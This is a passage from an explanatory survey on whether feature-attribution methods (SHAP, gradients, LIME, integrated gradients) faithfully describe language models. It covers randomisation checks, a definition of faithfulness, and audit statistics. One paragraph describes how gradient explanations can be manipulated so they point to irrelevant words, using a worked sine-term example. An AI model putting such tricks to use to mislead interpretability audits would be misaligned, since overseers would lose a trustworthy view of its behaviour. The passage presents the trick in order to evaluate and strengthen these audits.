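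The scores explain the probe, while the effects come from GPT-2 itself, and the two may use the same features differently, so these figures are not evidence that SHAP described the probe badly. The results for a linear probe support this reading. SHAP is exact for a linear model, yet its scores had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the direction of the effects in GPT-2. The three methods' scores are algebraically identical for a linear probe, so their perfect agreement there is uninformative.

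Another experiment used edits with a known effect. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, a feature that had changed ranked above one that hadn't about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, this happened 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads many changes over the features, each too small to detect. The study covers one layer of one small, old model, so the figures may well differ in other layers and models.

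### Randomised and manipulated models

A heat map may look sensible even if it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by replacing the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers. This erases what the classifiers learned, so their heat maps should change. Heat maps from plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant, kept producing similar ones, which mostly traced the outlines of objects.

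String matching would fail this check because it never uses the model, so randomising the weights would not change its scores for a given answer. Yet it had the best log-likelihood result in the comparison above. A method can therefore do very well on a removal test without using the model, if the task makes the important sentences easy to guess.

Randomisation has also cast doubt on the evidence for internal features. Madsen and colleagues report a 2026 result in which sparse autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on two common kinds of test. If this result holds, good results on those tests don't show that the model uses the features.

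*Explanation Bias is a Product* similarly uses a setting where neither particular words nor their positions should carry information about the correct label. If a method consistently favours certain words or positions there, the preference probably comes from the method. According to the paper, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are likely to be of limited help in this setting, because important words are hard to detect when the model relies on none in particular.

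Passing a randomisation check shows only that the scores depend on the model's weights. The scores may still be misleading, and someone who controls the model can deliberately make them so. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues merged a language model with a second network that dominated the gradients but hardly affected the predictions. The merged model's gradients then pointed to irrelevant words.

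It is easy to see how this is possible. Suppose the output doesn't depend on an input x at all, and someone adds

$$0.001 \times \sin(5000x)$$

to it. The output now changes by at most 0.001, which no user would notice, but the slope at x = 0 is 5. A gradient heat map would show x as very important. Integrated gradients would resist this particular trick, since its score for x can't exceed the change in the output. But the proof of the impossibility theorem shows that it is open to another one. Anyone who can alter the model's behaviour near the baseline can give a feature whatever score they like, without changing how the model behaves near real inputs.

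The scores can also change a lot when only the input changes. Yin and colleagues searched for synonym swaps that changed the ranking of the words as much as possible while hardly changing the model's output. On Yelp reviews, LIME's rankings before and after the swaps had a correlation of 0.002, compared with 0.832 for VaPGD. Some of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling. A method that always ranked words by their position in the sentence would get a perfect 1, so high stability isn't proof of quality. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation may be due to the model instead of the method.

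### Two conditions for faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues try to replace this collection of tests with a definition. They call a set of scores faithful, for a given model and a given family of changes, if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each change to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included inputs like the changed ones.

If Δ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ is the change that the scores predict, agreement requires

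$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

where ξ is the tolerance. The definition makes the user say which changes the scores are supposed to predict. For single removals, the scores from single removals agree perfectly, because they are the observed changes. For removing two words at once they may not, as the nut prompt shows.

Madsen and colleagues use the conditions to classify the familiar faults of common methods. Gradients lack agreement when the change removes a whole word, while occlusion and SHAP usually lack validity. The researchers claim that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that these methods will work, not that they always fail.

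The report comes from Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, and Nguyen co-wrote it. The definition suits their model well, since its training included masked text. The definition could still be right, but other researchers might choose a different one. Hase and colleagues, for instance, argued that an unfamiliar input's effect on a particular trained model is real. Validity also depends on how the model was trained, not on how it responds, so a model that has seen many masked prompts may still respond oddly to a new one.

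Agreement is the more important condition for someone who wants to know what the model will do. Scores can meet it without describing how the model produces its behaviour. Madsen and colleagues accept this. They limit their guarantee to specified questions and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

### Applying the same standard to distribution-based tests

Tests such as DBPA and DBSA, which compare whole samples of answers, do well on several of these points. They use the model's answers rather than its gradients, so the sine trick can't affect them. Swapping one ordinary word for another keeps the prompt natural, so validity is rarely a serious problem. An auditor can also run a simple counterpart to the randomisation check by comparing two samples of answers to the same prompt. A sound test at the 5% level should find a difference no more than about 5% of the time.

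If changing "John" to "Maria" in such a test shifts the answers to a legal question, the auditor has good evidence that this change of wording affects the answers to that question. But the auditor can't use the size of the effect, say a divergence of 0.3, to predict the effect of any other change, such as using "Anna" instead or changing the name and the town together.

It also doesn't reveal the computation behind the shift. The model might classify Maria as a woman, associate the name with a particular country, or respond to the name being less common in legal texts. Any of these could produce the same two samples of answers. The auditor can narrow down the possibilities by swapping in more names, such as other women's names and men's names from the same country. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct queries of this kind, but more than one computation could still fit the results, as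 with the two doubling programs described earlier.

Whether the shift carries over to other legal questions is a separate matter, and drawing more answers to the same question won't settle it. Suppose the effect of the name on the rate of "liable" varies between questions with a standard deviation τ. If the auditor asks N questions k times for each name, and each answer has a variance of σ², the standard error of the average effect is

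$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Nk}}$$

If a model answers "liable" 60% of the time, the variance of a single answer is σ² = 0.24. If the effect of changing the name also varies across questions with a standard deviation of τ = 0.10, asking one question 1,000 times for each of two names estimates the average effect with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, nearly all of it due to the choice of question. Asking 50 questions 20 times for each name also takes 2,000 answers, but reduces the standard error to about 2.6 points. The estimate applies to real use only if the 50 questions resemble the ones that real users ask, which no significance test can check.
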